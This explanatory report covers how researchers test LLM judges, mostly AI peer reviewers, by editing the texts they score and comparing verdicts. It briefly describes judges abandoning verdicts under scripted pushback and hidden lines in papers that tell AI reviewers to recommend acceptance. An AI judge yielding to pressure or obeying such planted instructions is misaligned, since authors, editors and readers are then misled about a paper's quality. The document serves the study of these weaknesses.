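# Testing LLM judges by altering what they evaluate: how perturbation studies are designed and read

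## What is a perturbation study of an LLM judge?

An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used to score a text, rank it against another, or accept or reject it. A perturbation study tests the judge by altering what it reads. A researcher has the judge score a text, changes one quality of the text, has the judge score the new version, and compares the two scores. If the change made the text clearly worse but the score did not change, the researcher has found a flaw that the score does not reflect.

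*Jagged Judges* (2026), a preprint from Meta, describes how such verdicts are used to compare models in benchmarks, to classify content in live products, and to train new models, where a judge stands in for a human rater. A blind spot probably does the most harm in training, since a model that learns from a judge's scores isn't corrected for anything the judge misses.

Scientific peer review is a newer use of LLM judges. The working paper *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) calls the AAAI-26 conference the largest deployment to date. The conference's organisers, from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by the team that built the system,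 reports that it wrote all the reviews in under 24 hours, for less than a dollar a paper. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. The organisers had ruled out scores beforehand in AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), and AAAI is keeping to that for its 2027 conference. The system was therefore a judge only in a loose sense, since it listed strengths and weaknesses and left the verdict to people. Still, 13.8% of the committee members who chose to answer a survey reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

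The evidence on LLM reviewers that do give scores comes from experiments. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a study in which six OpenAI models scored 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference on nine criteria, each from 1 to 5. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper, though the conference had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions.

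### One paper, scored twice

Suppose a paper presents a program that predicts which hospital patients will return within a month, and reports that it is right in 84% of cases. One paragraph describes the validation procedure: the authors set aside the records of 2,000 patients, trained the program on the rest, and measured its accuracy only on those 2,000. A judge reads the paper and gives it 3 out of 4 for soundness and 7 out of 10 overall. These scores are the *baseline*, the judge's output on the unaltered material.

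A tester now deletes the validation paragraph, changes nothing else, and submits the paper to the same judge with the same instructions. Suppose the soundness score stays at 3 and the overall score drops from 7 to 6. The raw result is the change in each score, 0 for soundness and minus 1 for overall.

The deletion is a *perturbation*, or edit, which is a deliberate, controlled change to what the judge evaluates. It targets one *quality dimension*, a named aspect of quality. Here the dimension is soundness, roughly whether the methods and evidence support the claims; others in peer review are contribution, presentation, tone and completeness. The deletion is a *quality-changing edit* because it lowers the paper's correct score. Without the paragraph, a reader can't tell whether the authors tested the program on patients from its training data, so the 84% is weaker evidence.

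The preprint *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to 508 papers accepted for the 2024 meeting of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It uses accepted papers because a sound original has strengths that an edit can damage. One edit removes or conceals technical details, much like the deletion above. Other edits alter a paper's reviews or the authors' rebuttal to those reviews, always one component at a time. For those edits, the LLM acts as a *meta-reviewer*, a judge that reads the paper, its reviews and the rebuttal and gives the overall verdict.

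The invented paper may have lost its point because the validation was missing, but several other things could also have caused the loss. Most of the terms used in these studies exist to distinguish between these possible causes.

A language model can return different scores for the same text, so the tester has the judge score the unaltered paper several more times. If the overall score varies between 6 and 7 across those runs, a drop from 7 to 6 after an alteration doesn't show that the alteration lowered the score. The size of this variation is the *noise floor*.

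Besides removing a procedure, the deletion made the paper shorter, and it may have left a later phrase such as "the patients described above" referring to nothing, which a judge could penalise as careless writing. Any change an edit makes besides the intended one is an *off-target change*. An edit can also barely change the intended quality, or not change it at all. If the results section repeats that the authors kept 2,000 records back, the deletion took away very little, and a judge is right to keep its score the same. Testers can catch this with a *manipulation check*, which confirms before any judging that the edit changed the intended quality, for instance by having readers compare the two versions without knowing which is the original.

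The control is a *neutral edit*, which leaves the correct score the same. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) uses neutral edits such as converting American spelling to British. If the invented paper also loses a point when its spelling is changed, the point it lost when its validation procedure was removed is poor evidence that the judge responds to soundness.

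The writer of an edit can also affect the score. Testers often have an LLM do the rewriting, and a judge may show *self-preference*, a tendency to give higher scores to text written by itself or a similar model. If an LLM writes a fluent sentence to bridge the gap left by a clumsy deletion, the edited text could score higher than the original. King and Worthington faced a related problem when they used an LLM, GPT-5.5, to choose between human reviews and reviews written by Claude Opus 4.8. They picked a judge from a different model family and also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style explained the judge's preference.

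Testers repeat the procedure over many papers, because one is not enough to support a general conclusion. *Sensitivity* is how often, or how far, the judge's output changes under quality-changing edits. *Invariance* is how often the output stays the same under neutral edits. A small study will miss most real differences, so failing to find one is not enough to show that scores stayed the same. In an *equivalence test*, testers fix a margin in advance, such as half a point, and check whether the data rule out a larger difference.

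### Why nobody needs to know the true score

There is no good way to find out whether 7 out of 10 was the right score for the hospital paper. Human reviewers of the same manuscript often disagree, which King and Worthington list among the well-known defects of peer review. Dycke and Gurevych add that parts of a review depend on when someone wrote it. For example, whether a result beats the state of the art depends on what other papers had reported by that month.

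The paired design avoids this problem. Two reviewers who would give the hospital paper a 5 and an 8 can still agree that it is worse without its validation procedure, and the tester needs only that agreement. They can also reach that agreement from the paper alone, without knowing the field's latest results. The design also cancels out a judge's general leniency, because a judge that adds two points to every score adds them to both versions, which leaves the difference unchanged.

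This has limits at the ends of the scale. A paper that already has the lowest possible score can't lose points, and if a judge accepts every paper, as some of Verma's models nearly did, its accept-or-reject decisions can't change, though its numerical scores still may. Even when two scores differ in the right direction, both may be wrong. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) concede in *MAWILE*, a preprint about a tool for auditing judges, that the tool measures sensitivity and not necessarily correctness. To show that the models were lenient, Verma had to compare their decisions with the conference's real acceptance rate, because paired scoring alone couldn't have shown it.

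The judge's output doesn't have to be a number. Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI-26 system, which gives no scores, by planting errors in published papers and checking whether its reviews identified them. Across 783 altered papers, the system caught 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single plain prompt. Another LLM decided what counted as caught, so any mistakes it made affect these figures. Dycke and Gurevych directly compare the reviews of the original and altered versions of a paper, counting how many comments concern the research logic and how many are positive.

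### What agreement with human ratings leaves out

The more common way to check a judge is to collect human ratings and count how often the judge matches them. But in ordinary texts, good qualities tend to occur together. A careful paper tends to be well organised and properly formatted as well as sound, so a judge that responds only to polish will match human raters much of the time. An edit that removes the validation but keeps the polish separates soundness from polish.

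In the preprint *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors on MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers in which people voted for the better of two. The predictors used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, and matched 67.4% of the human votes, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge that agreed with two-thirds of the votes on this set would therefore have shown very little. Chen and colleagues are unsure why the figure is so high, but say the voters may have chosen largely by length, which would make agreement with their votes even less informative.

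How often a judge matches the reference answers is also a poor guide to how steady it is. Hassell and colleagues ran three judges on MT-Bench items. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the reference answers most often, at 59%, yet neutral edits changed about 12% of its verdicts. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, matched only about half, but neutral edits changed less than 3% of its verdicts. Gemma also missed more of the deliberate damage than either of the other judges, so its steadiness doesn't show that it was the better judge. A judge can be steady because it hardly responds to any edit, including those that make an answer worse.

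### Where the two expectations come from

Each edit in these studies is paired with an expectation that the score should change or that it should stay the same. This pairing goes back to CheckList, a method for testing language models of all kinds that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*. They argued that the standard measure, accuracy on held-out examples, often overestimates a model because those examples share the biases of the training data. Software engineers had faced a similar problem with programs whose correct output nobody knows. A tester may not know how many hotels a booking site should list for Lisbon, but adding a price limit should never make the list longer. Engineers call this kind of check a metamorphic test.

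Ribeiro and colleagues applied the idea to text, using two kinds of test that don't require labeled data. In an *invariance test*, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one place name for another in a tweet to an airline. The sentiment a model assigns to the tweet should stay the same. In a *directional expectation test*, the tester makes a change with a known effect, such as adding "You are lame." to the tweet, after which the sentiment should not become more positive. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the place-name tests and 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase.

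The airline example is a lenient directional test. A model that ignored the insult would pass, since its output would not have become more positive. For an LLM judge, it matters whether the test requires the score to fall or only not to rise. The hospital paper's unchanged soundness score meets the weaker requirement but not the stronger one. Chen and colleagues use the stronger requirement and count a judge as valid only if its verdict changes whenever the correct verdict does.

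They also argue that research on judges adopted CheckList's invariance tests but neglected its directional tests. That seems too strong, at least for peer review. Li and colleagues had run both kinds of test there in 2025, and Dycke and Gurevych had used both edits that damage a paper's reasoning and edits that leave it intact.

### Material, instructions and pressure

Testers of LLM judges vary three different things, and the results are easy to mix up because all of them appear as changed verdicts.

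The hospital example alters the text under evaluation. A tester can instead keep the text fixed and alter the judge's prompt or the rubric that defines what each score means. Hassell and colleagues' tool makes both kinds of change. When they reordered the parts of a rubric without changing its content, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 15.9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench items, compared with 4.0% when they merely ran it again.

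The tester can also leave both unchanged and challenge the verdict after the judge gives it. In *Jagged Judges*, the Meta researchers replied to verdicts with mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority, or a made-up claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. Across nine models, this scripted pushback changed between 25% and 71% of verdicts, while repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt changed 2% to 9%. The researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so the rates for ordinary items may well be lower.

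This report covers only edits to the text being judged. Rewording the judge's instructions or arguing with the judge doesn't change the quality of that text, so neither can show whether the score changes with quality.

Peer review has some borderline cases. A hostile rebuttal resembles pressure, but it counts as part of the material because the meta-reviewer reads it before giving any verdict and is supposed to weigh it. A hidden line in a paper that tells an AI reviewer to recommend acceptance is harder to classify, because it is an instruction placed inside the material. AAAI treats such lines as attacks and lists them among the ethics violations for its 2027 conference. Testing a judge against them is a security exercise, with different aims from deleting a validation procedure to see how the soundness score changes.

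## How are edits built along one dimension of quality?

In the hospital paper, one paragraph described the validation procedure and little else, so the tester could lower the paper's soundness by deleting it. Most papers are harder to edit because authors mention the same procedure in the abstract, the methods and a table caption, and a sentence that reports accuracy often also claims that the work is new. To lower one quality without changing the others, a tester has to define it, find the passages that affect it, and rewrite them while leaving the surrounding text intact.

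Li and colleagues gave a language model a definition of each dimension and told it to make the matching passages worse. Dycke and Gurevych had a model map a paper's reasoning before changing that reasoning at one point. This second method takes more work, but the tester has a clearer idea of what is wrong with the edited paper.

### Nine edits to papers, reviews and rebuttals

Li and colleagues divide a submission into the paper, its reviews and the authors' rebuttal, and define three edits for each. They took the dimensions for papers from the reviewer guidelines of several conferences. The dimensions are soundness, contribution (whether the work differs from earlier publications) and presentation (whether a well-prepared reader can tell what the authors did and why).

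Their published examples come mostly from a paper on CodeSage, a family of models for searching and classifying computer code.

| Component | Dimension | Example (before → after) | How the edit is made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Contribution | The model outperforms its predecessors "significantly" → it "achieves perfect accuracy, unmatched by any prior model" | GPT-4o rewrites |
| Paper | Soundness | A named dataset, nine listed programming languages and three model sizes → "a diverse dataset spanning multiple programming languages" | GPT-4o rewrites |
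| Paper | Presentation | "a vast amount of code data" → "a vast qty of code data" | GPT-4o rewrites |
| Review | Tone | "a novel two-step pretraining methodology" → "a so-called novel two-step pretraining methodology" | GPT-4o rewrites |
| Review | Factual correctness | No such complaint → a false complaint that the authors tested only code classification | GPT-4o writes the claim, a rule inserts it |
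| Review | Conclusion | Rating of 6 → rating of 1 | String replacement |
| Rebuttal | Tone | Thanks for recognising the work → thanks, "even if the critique seems to overlook the substantial groundwork" | GPT-4o rewrites |
| Rebuttal | Presentation | "Thank you for acknowledging the novelty" → "Thnak you acknowlidging the novlty" | GPT-4o rewrites |
| Rebuttal | Completeness | An answer to the reviewer's main question → a promise to "consider suggestions" | Probably GPT-4o; the descriptions conflict |

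The study alters only one component at a time, so a changed verdict can't come from an edit elsewhere. But when the paper is altered, the meta-reviewer still sees reviews by people who read the original. If the paper's validation procedure has been removed, the meta-reviewer may learn about it from those reviews. Li and colleagues also give the altered papers to a judge that reads only the paper, which doesn't have this extra source.

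The instructions give GPT-4o specific edits to make for each dimension. For contribution, the model inserts claims to be first, adds comparisons without evidence, and removes references to the work on which the paper builds. For soundness, it removes validation procedures, statistical tests, and details such as batch sizes and random seeds, and it replaces exact descriptions with vague ones, so that a "5-layer CNN" becomes a "deep neural network". For presentation, it adds two or three spelling mistakes per paragraph, breaks subject-verb agreement, and swaps technical terms for poor synonyms. The prompt also tells it to preserve the meaning, which seems to conflict with the prompt's own example of changing "backpropagation", the standard method for training neural networks, to "feedback process".

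Spelling mistakes can be added anywhere in a paper, but exaggerated claims of novelty fit only in some sections. To decide where the contribution and soundness edits belonged, the researchers collected 1,149 distinct section names from their papers and, using a human-guided coding procedure, linked 781 to contribution and 699 to soundness. These numbers add up to more than 1,149, so at least 331 names must be on both lists. This overlap is reasonable, since an experiments section usually supports the paper's claims and also highlights its advance over earlier work. Within a shared section, however, keeping the two dimensions separate depends on GPT-4o following an instruction to change only the relevant sentences.

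GPT-4o returns only the first and last few words of the passage to be changed and a new version of that passage, which then replaces the old one in the paper. GPT-4o is prompted to keep the length similar so that the damaged paper won't also be conspicuously short.

The number of these replacements varies a lot between dimensions. The average paper received about 13 contribution edits, 11 soundness edits and 54 presentation edits. If a judge reacted more strongly to bad presentation than to missing methods, this could be partly because there were about five times as many presentation edits.

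For false criticisms, GPT-4o writes a set of untrue claims about each paper and explains why each is false and why it would count as a weakness. A rule-based step then picks three at random for each review and adds them to the section on weaknesses. The conclusion edit needs no model. It changes only the overall rating, from favourable to strong reject, so the review in the published example still gives the paper 3 out of 4 for soundness while rating it 1 out of 10 overall. The study counts 1,960 replaced ratings and 5,880 false claims, at three per review, which implies that it changed every review of a paper together. With nearly four reviews per paper, the meta-reviewer would have faced unanimous reviews, a much stronger signal than one dissenting reviewer.

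The paper is less clear about how the researchers made rebuttals incomplete. One passage of the appendix lists this edit among the simple string replacements, but another gives a GPT-4o prompt for it, and the paper's statistics count it among the model-written edits. If GPT-4o, which was also the main judge, rewrote the rebuttals, self-preference could raise the scores of the damaged versions.

### Breaking one link in the reasoning

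Removing methodological details leaves a reader unsure whether a paper is sound. Dycke and Gurevych wanted papers whose reasoning was definitely faulty but whose other qualities were intact. They started from a model of what a sound empirical paper contains, which they call its *research logic*.

The model has four kinds of statement. In the hospital paper, the *method* is to train the program on some records and test it on 2,000 others. The *results* might be an accuracy of 84% for the new program and 81% for the best earlier one. The *conclusion* would then be that the new program predicts better on these patients. The *finding*, which is the paper's contribution to general knowledge, might be that its way of reading patient records helps predict readmissions better. In a graph of the model, arrows run from statements to the statements they support.

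A result is defined as sound if and only if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it. A conclusion is sound if and only if all the results under it are sound and together support it. A finding is sound if and only if the same holds for its conclusions. A paper is sound only if all its findings are.

Dycke and Gurevych also assume that every supporting statement is necessary, so breaking one link is enough to make the finding above it unsound. This assumption makes testing easier but is often untrue of real papers. A finding based on five datasets may still be sound without one of them, and a judge may then be right to leave its assessment unchanged.

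These edits leave the method unchanged and introduce errors into the reasoning that builds on it. A reviewer needs to know the field to judge whether a method follows good practice, but mostly needs just the paper to judge whether results of 84% and 81% support the word "better". A missed error of this kind is therefore harder to attribute to a lack of background knowledge.

A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, extracts the graph. It identifies the research goal, lists the contributions the authors claim, keeps the empirical ones, and ranks them by relevance to the goal. Then it finds the conclusions and results, links each to what it supports, and records where the paper mentions it. It revises its output once at each step, and extraction takes about five minutes per paper. Human annotators found 77% of the extracted statements they checked to be factually accurate.

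The model can use the graph to make three kinds of damaging edits. A *finding edit* overstates or changes the finding so that its conclusions no longer support it. The model turns a correlation into a causal claim, reverses cause and effect in a causal claim, or removes conditions that limit the finding. In one example, the model changed a finding that a speech model had outperformed text-only systems and earlier speech models into a claim that it "outperforms all existing models".

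In a *conclusion edit*, the model invents a result that fits the paper's topic and adds it to the conclusion. For example, it adds "an even greater improvement of 7%" to a reported 5% gain in accuracy. A *result edit* weakens or negates a result but leaves the conclusion that depends on it unchanged. In a paper on whether ChatGPT can assess personality, the model lowered a consistency score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807.

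The model then revises the other passages that state the altered point, including table entries and figure captions where necessary. If it reversed a causal claim in the abstract but left the old version in the final section, a judge could notice the contradiction without following any of the reasoning, and the test would only measure whether the judge can spot inconsistencies. Damaged papers have changes in 2.6 places on average. The figures themselves are unchanged, which is acceptable here because the reviewing systems under test read only text.

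Finally, another model call checks the damaged paper. If the paper fails the check, the procedure moves to the next most important finding. Dycke and Gurevych obtained 391 damaged versions of 133 papers this way.

The speech-model example closely resembles the first row of the table above. Li and colleagues treat a claim to beat every earlier model as damage to contribution, since it exaggerates what is new. Dycke and Gurevych treat nearly the same claim as damage to soundness, since the experiments don't support it. Both choices are defensible, but a judge that lowered only its soundness score would look wrong in the first study and right in the second. Readers therefore need to know how the researchers defined a dimension to interpret an edit's label.

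### What a good edit has to satisfy

Dycke and Gurevych took four requirements for their edits from earlier work on counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that show what a model's output depends on.

An edit must be *relevant*, which here means that it directly harms soundness. Changing the hospital's name in the readmission paper would not qualify. An edit must also be *minimal*, altering only what bears on soundness, so a rewrite that removes the validation procedure and also muddles the paragraph would fail. It must be *plausible*, meaning that the text remains fluent, coherent and on topic. An accuracy of 840% would damage the paper, but a judge could reject that figure without understanding the study. Finally, the edits as a set must be *diverse*.

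Using several kinds of edit matters because a reviewer may catch one kind much more often than another. *ProReviewer* (2026) later reused 115 of the damaged papers to compare its own LLM reviewer with others. One of the others, AI-Scientist-v2, mentioned 27% of the errors in conclusions and 26% of those in results, but only 9% of those in findings. Testing it with only finding edits would have made it look about a third as good at spotting faulty reasoning as testing it with only conclusion edits.

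The requirements can also conflict. Applying a change consistently throughout the paper makes it more plausible but alters more text, and an edit small enough to be clearly minimal may do little harm to the paper's quality.

For comparison, Dycke and Gurevych made four kinds of neutral edit:

- They had a model rewrite active sentences as passive ones and the reverse, in 40% of paragraphs.
- They switched between American and British spelling, also in 40% of paragraphs.
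- They added minor spelling and grammar mistakes to 20% of paragraphs.
- They changed the layout, with extra white space and with tables and figure captions moved to the end.

The neutral edits alter at least as much text as the damaging ones, so a judge that reacts only to the amount of change should react to both. But they are neutral only for soundness. Li and colleagues used spelling mistakes to lower a paper's presentation quality, and a judge that takes a point off the presentation score for them is correct. A tester who reuses the spelling edit as a control therefore needs to look at the soundness score, or justify why a few typos shouldn't affect the overall score.

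### Rules, models and people as editors

Rule-based editing takes the fewest resources and is the most exact method. The program that changes a rating from 6 to 1 does the same thing every time, and anyone can verify what it did. But rules of this kind work on the surface of a text. Such a program can delete every third sentence but can't identify which one states the evidence for the main claim, so rule-based damage to soundness tends to be either crude or accidental.

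Language models can quickly make changes that depend on meaning. Once the graph exists, Dycke and Gurevych's pipeline needs about two minutes to make a damaging edit. But a change that a model labels as an error may be harmless. When two people inspected 35 of the model-written errors that Biswas and colleagues had used to test the AAAI-26 system, they agreed on only 22 as errors that a review should mention.

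People can draw on their knowledge of the mistakes their colleagues make, but editing by hand is slow. Dycke and Gurevych point out that an earlier study with errors inserted by hand covered only 13 short texts. Li and colleagues made 79,302 edits. Even at five minutes per edit, which is optimistic for someone who has to understand the paper first, a human editor would have needed about 6,600 hours.

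Errors written by humans aren't necessarily realistic either. An expert who plants an error knows it is wrong, whereas a researcher who makes one unknowingly has usually built the rest of the paper around it. Some testers therefore use retracted papers, whose errors are real. But these papers have no version without the error to compare them with, and Dycke and Gurevych add that many were retracted for problems a judge can't detect from the paper alone, such as plagiarised figures.

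Dycke and Gurevych concede that their constructed errors probably differ from natural ones, but they argue that a reviewing system which fails on constructed flaws will also fail on real papers. This seems too strong, because a system could miss an invented 7% improvement and still recognise a common statistical mistake that appeared often in its training data. They are right, however, that success on constructed flaws does not guarantee success on real papers.

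Several recent benchmarks split the work between programs and a language model. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a program scans a paper's source file for passages worth altering, such as equations, theorems and paragraphs that make a claim. A language model picks some of them, writes the replacements and explains why each is an error. A second program discards replacements that change nothing, overlap with another edit or break the formatting. Such a program can't check whether the new text is wrong, and when the researchers audited 40 edits by hand, they accepted 33. This still seems the most sensible method for edits that damage soundness, provided that people inspect a sample.

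### Why several doses tell more than one

A tester also has to choose how much damage to do. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, a small single-author preprint, makes the amount adjustable. The test starts with a good answer to a question, damages a copy by rule, and asks the judge which of the two is better, once in each order. Five rules do the damage to text:

- `truncate` cuts sentences from the end.
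- `shuffle` reorders sentences.
- `number_corrupt` changes numbers.
- `drop_entities` removes names and similar words.
- `repeat_pad` appends repeated sentences, which makes the worse answer the longer one and so exposes judges that reward length.

Another nine rules damage the records of AI agents that use software tools, for instance by swapping one tool for another, inventing a tool call or ending the task halfway. KC applies the text rules in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili, although the rule for names relies partly on capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic scripts don't have.

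Each text edit has two severity levels, 0.3 and 0.6. Truncation, for example, removes the last three sentences of a ten-sentence answer at 0.3 and the last six at 0.6.

Suppose two judges don't change an answer's score when three sentences are removed, so they look equally insensitive. If removing six sentences lowers the first judge's score by three points but doesn't change the second's, the first judge has a high threshold and the second may not respond to missing content at all. Testing only the removal of six sentences would also have separated the judges, but it wouldn't have shown that the first ignores moderate damage.

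Testing an edit at several doses also helps rule out other explanations for a lower score. If a judge lowers its score because the edit left an awkward join in the text, the drop should be about the same whether the edit removed a little or a lot. A drop that grows with the dose fits better with a response to the damage itself. This reasoning fails when a side effect also grows with the dose. Truncation at 0.6 removes more information than truncation at 0.3, but it also leaves a shorter answer, so a judge that favors longer answers would produce the same pattern.

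BabelJudge doesn't show how judges respond to dose, because KC pools the results for both severities. The two severities may also add the same amount of padding. The printed formula for the number of added sentences is *s* × (0.5 + *s*), rounded up, where *s* is the severity. Before rounding, this gives 0.24 at the lower severity and 0.66 at the higher, so both add one sentence.

*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) provides a clearer example from outside peer review. It concerns judges that assess whether entries in different databases describe the same thing. On one dataset, GPT-4o-mini lowered its average score by 0.44 points when the researchers withheld 30% of the evidence and by 0.69 when they withheld half. With two other prompts, the drops were smaller but also grew when more evidence was withheld, from 0.18 to 0.29 and from 0.17 to 0.23. Testing two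 amounts is enough to show that the drop grows, but not to locate a threshold.

Removals can be measured as a percentage, such as 30% or 50%, but errors in a scientific paper have no natural unit. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) instead grade errors by severity as subtle, clear or blatant. In mathematics, a subtle error flips the sign of a minor term, a clear one swaps an operator, and a blatant one produces an equation whose units make no sense. For citations, the scale runs from a slightly misquoted value to a reversed conclusion. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 papers, and most reviewing systems were more likely to detect the more severe ones.

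They warn that the levels are comparable only within one type of error. A subtle general error can be a typo, which matters far less than a wrong sign. The levels also combine how much harm an error does with how easy it is to see. Percentages that total more than 100 are easy to spot but may be a harmless slip in one table, while a small change to a formula can invalidate a paper and escape most readers. Visibility is the natural scale for testing whether a judge detects errors, but testing its scores requires a scale of harm, because a more visible error doesn't always deserve a lower score.

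### One sentence, three edits

Suppose the hospital paper contains this sentence:

> We tested the program on 2,000 records that we had kept out of training, and it was right in 84% of cases, against 81% for the best earlier method.

A contribution edit in the manner of Li and colleagues exaggerates the novelty and removes the earlier work:

> We tested the first program ever to predict readmissions on 2,000 records that we had kept out of training, and it was right in an unprecedented 84% of cases.

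The edit keeps the validation procedure but has to remove the comparison with 81%, because a program can't be the first of its kind and also beat an earlier one. The tester would also have to remove the earlier method from the rest of the paper. Because the comparison was also evidence, removing it makes the paper somewhat less sound.

A soundness edit leaves the claim to progress alone and hides how the authors tested it:

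> We tested the program on patient records, and it was right in 84% of cases, against 81% for the best earlier method.

A milder edit would delete only the number of records. Dycke and Gurevych's result edit would instead keep the procedure and lower 84% to 80%, without changing the paper's conclusion that the new program was better.

Li and colleagues have no tone edit for papers, so suppose that the authors repeat the original sentence in their rebuttal, to a reviewer who asked about testing. The edit adds an insult:

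> We tested the program on 2,000 records that we had kept out of training. It was right in 84% of cases, compared with 81% for the best earlier method.

The edited text still includes the size of the test set, its separation from the training data, and both accuracy figures. If the meta-reviewer's score falls by more than its noise floor, either the insult or the ten extra words caused the drop.

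## Who decides how the score ought to move?

When the tester deleted the validation paragraph from the hospital paper, it seemed obvious that the soundness score should fall. Someone still had to decide that a lower score was correct. If that decision was wrong, the tester would mark a judge down for a correct answer.

Chen and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let *v*(*x*, *c*) be the correct verdict on a text *x* under a criterion *c*, and let *T* be an edit. The edit is neutral if *v*(*T*(*x*), *c*) = *v*(*x*, *c*) and quality-changing if the two verdicts differ. The definition does not depend on the judge's output, so the judge's scores cannot determine which kind of edit *T* is.

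Whether an edit should change the score depends on the criterion as well as the edit. Rewriting a chatty sentence in textbook prose is neutral if the judge is deciding whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, but quality-changing if the judge is rating tone. When Hassell and colleagues used MT-Bench, their tool's planning model left changes of length out of the neutral edits because the scoring rubric rewarded depth, so a longer answer might deserve a higher score. Under a rubric that covered only factual accuracy, changing the length could have been a fair control.

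Testers also can't decide how an edit should affect the score by counting the changed words. Changing "some patients" to "all patients" replaces one word and can make a claim false, while a complete rewrite of a paragraph can leave its claims unchanged.

The expected change also depends on what the judge returns. Hassell and colleagues deliberately damage answers only for judges that score one answer at a time. If a judge picks the better of two answers, the better one may still be better after it is damaged, so the correct choice would not change. In their MT-Bench example, scored from 1 to 10, they counted a one-point change after a neutral edit as no change, but any drop after a damaging edit as a success. A judge that took off one point after every edit would therefore have passed both tests.

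### Rude authors and exaggerated novelty

Li and colleagues made authors' rebuttals hostile and expected the meta-reviewer's overall score to fall. They grant that tone does not directly affect soundness, but argue that an offensive reply could legitimately lower the overall assessment. When they made the reviews hostile instead, they expected the score to stay the same, because a good meta-reviewer should recognise and discount a malicious review.

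The expectation for rebuttals is hard to defend if the overall score is a score for the paper. The hospital program predicts readmissions equally well whether or not its authors are polite. The expectation would be easier to defend if the instructions told the meta-reviewer to weigh how constructively the authors had responded. Without such an instruction, a score that doesn't change after an insult is poor evidence of a flaw, and may be what a fair editor would want. A score that rose after an insult would be wrong with or without that instruction.

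Li and colleagues expected the meta-reviewer's score to stay the same when they edited the reviews, but some of their edits could justify a lower score. In one example, "The evaluation seems limited" becomes "The evaluation is fatally flawed". The new sentence is ruder, but it also alleges a much worse fault, which gives a meta-reviewer that takes reviewers seriously some reason to lower the score. Another edit changed favourable ratings to strong rejections, and weighing the reviewers' verdicts is part of a meta-reviewer's job. A careful meta-reviewer might notice that the ratings no longer matched the comments, but it's not obvious that it should then ignore the ratings altogether.

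The right score change is even harder to decide when a paper exaggerates its novelty. Li and colleagues expected the score to fall when a paper made claims such as being the first to propose a method, because a diligent reviewer would question them. But a human reviewer can look up earlier work, and they gave their LLM reviewer only the edited paper, without its citations to closely related work.

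The exaggeration doesn't change how far the work differs from earlier publications, so on a strict reading the correct contribution score stays the same. If misleading readers counts against a paper, the overall score should fall. But a judge that sees only the text, with no mention of competing work, could reasonably take a claim to be first as a sign of greater novelty and raise the score.

The dispute mostly goes away if the paper itself contradicts the exaggeration. If a paper claims perfect accuracy but its own table reports 84%, any reader can see the error without consulting other papers. When a paper claims to be the first to do something, with no evidence in the text, the tester should either give the judge access to the literature or stop expecting the score to fall.

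### When one model writes, checks and judges

Many testers leave these decisions to a language model, which is risky if the model is also the judge. Suppose a model doesn't register that deleting "may" makes a claim stronger. Asked to certify damaging edits, it rejects those that delete "may", because they seem to change nothing. As the judge, it then meets only damage that it can notice, and its sensitivity looks high. If the tester had instead proposed deleting "may" as a neutral edit, the model would have approved it and then kept its score, which would have counted as invariance. The same blind spot improves both results. (Self-preference is a separate problem.)

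Chen and colleagues ran into a similar problem. Their quality-changing edits make a scientific claim go further than its evidence supports, in one of two ways. A *scope* edit widens what the claim covers, for instance from one river basin to all basins. A *strength* edit keeps the coverage but makes the claim more certain, for instance by changing "may improve" to "improves". An early version of their pipeline kept an edit only if a checking model classified it as widening the claim. The model rejected all 12 strength edits, with notes that recorded each change but described it as unimportant.

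The researchers then stopped using the model's verdict to filter edits but kept recording it. The model classified the edited sentence as claiming more in 24.1% of 957 scope edits and 8.8% of 794 strength edits. When people labelled a set of such edits, a majority confirmed 81% of the scope edits and 90% of the strength edits. Filtering by the model's verdict would have discarded most of the usable edits, especially the strength edits.

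Using different models to edit, validate and judge helps, but models trained on similar text may share blind spots. The choice of editor can also affect a judge's measured sensitivity, even when another model validates the edits. Hassell and colleagues' tool lets users assign the three jobs to separate models and drops variants that fail validation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected 48.6% of the damaged items when Qwen 3.8 Max wrote the edits and 67.6% when Kimi K3 did. On average, switching the editor shifted detection rates by 7.5 percentage points, but it shifted the rate at which neutral edits changed verdicts by only 0.5 points.

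### Letting people fix the direction

Chen and colleagues' answer was to keep models for the mechanical work and let people decide which version of a sentence claims too much. The protocol has four steps:

1. A model from one family makes a single change to a scientific sentence. Its instructions are to keep the facts and the register, and to keep the length within 10%.
2. A model from a second family checks that the facts are the same, that the intended feature changed and that the register is comparable. This step and the length limit removed 24.2% of the candidates, mostly for their length.
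3. Human annotators decide the direction.
4. Judges from neither of the two families score the sentences.

The annotators see the two sentences in random order, with the evidence from the source article. They don't know which sentence is the original, what kind of edit the model made or how any model judged it. Neutral and quality-changing pairs are mixed, because an annotator who recognised a batch of neutral pairs could guess the answers. For each pair, annotators say whether the first sentence, the second or neither claims more than the evidence supports, or that they can't tell. They must also quote any words that go too far and say whether the two sentences state the same facts.

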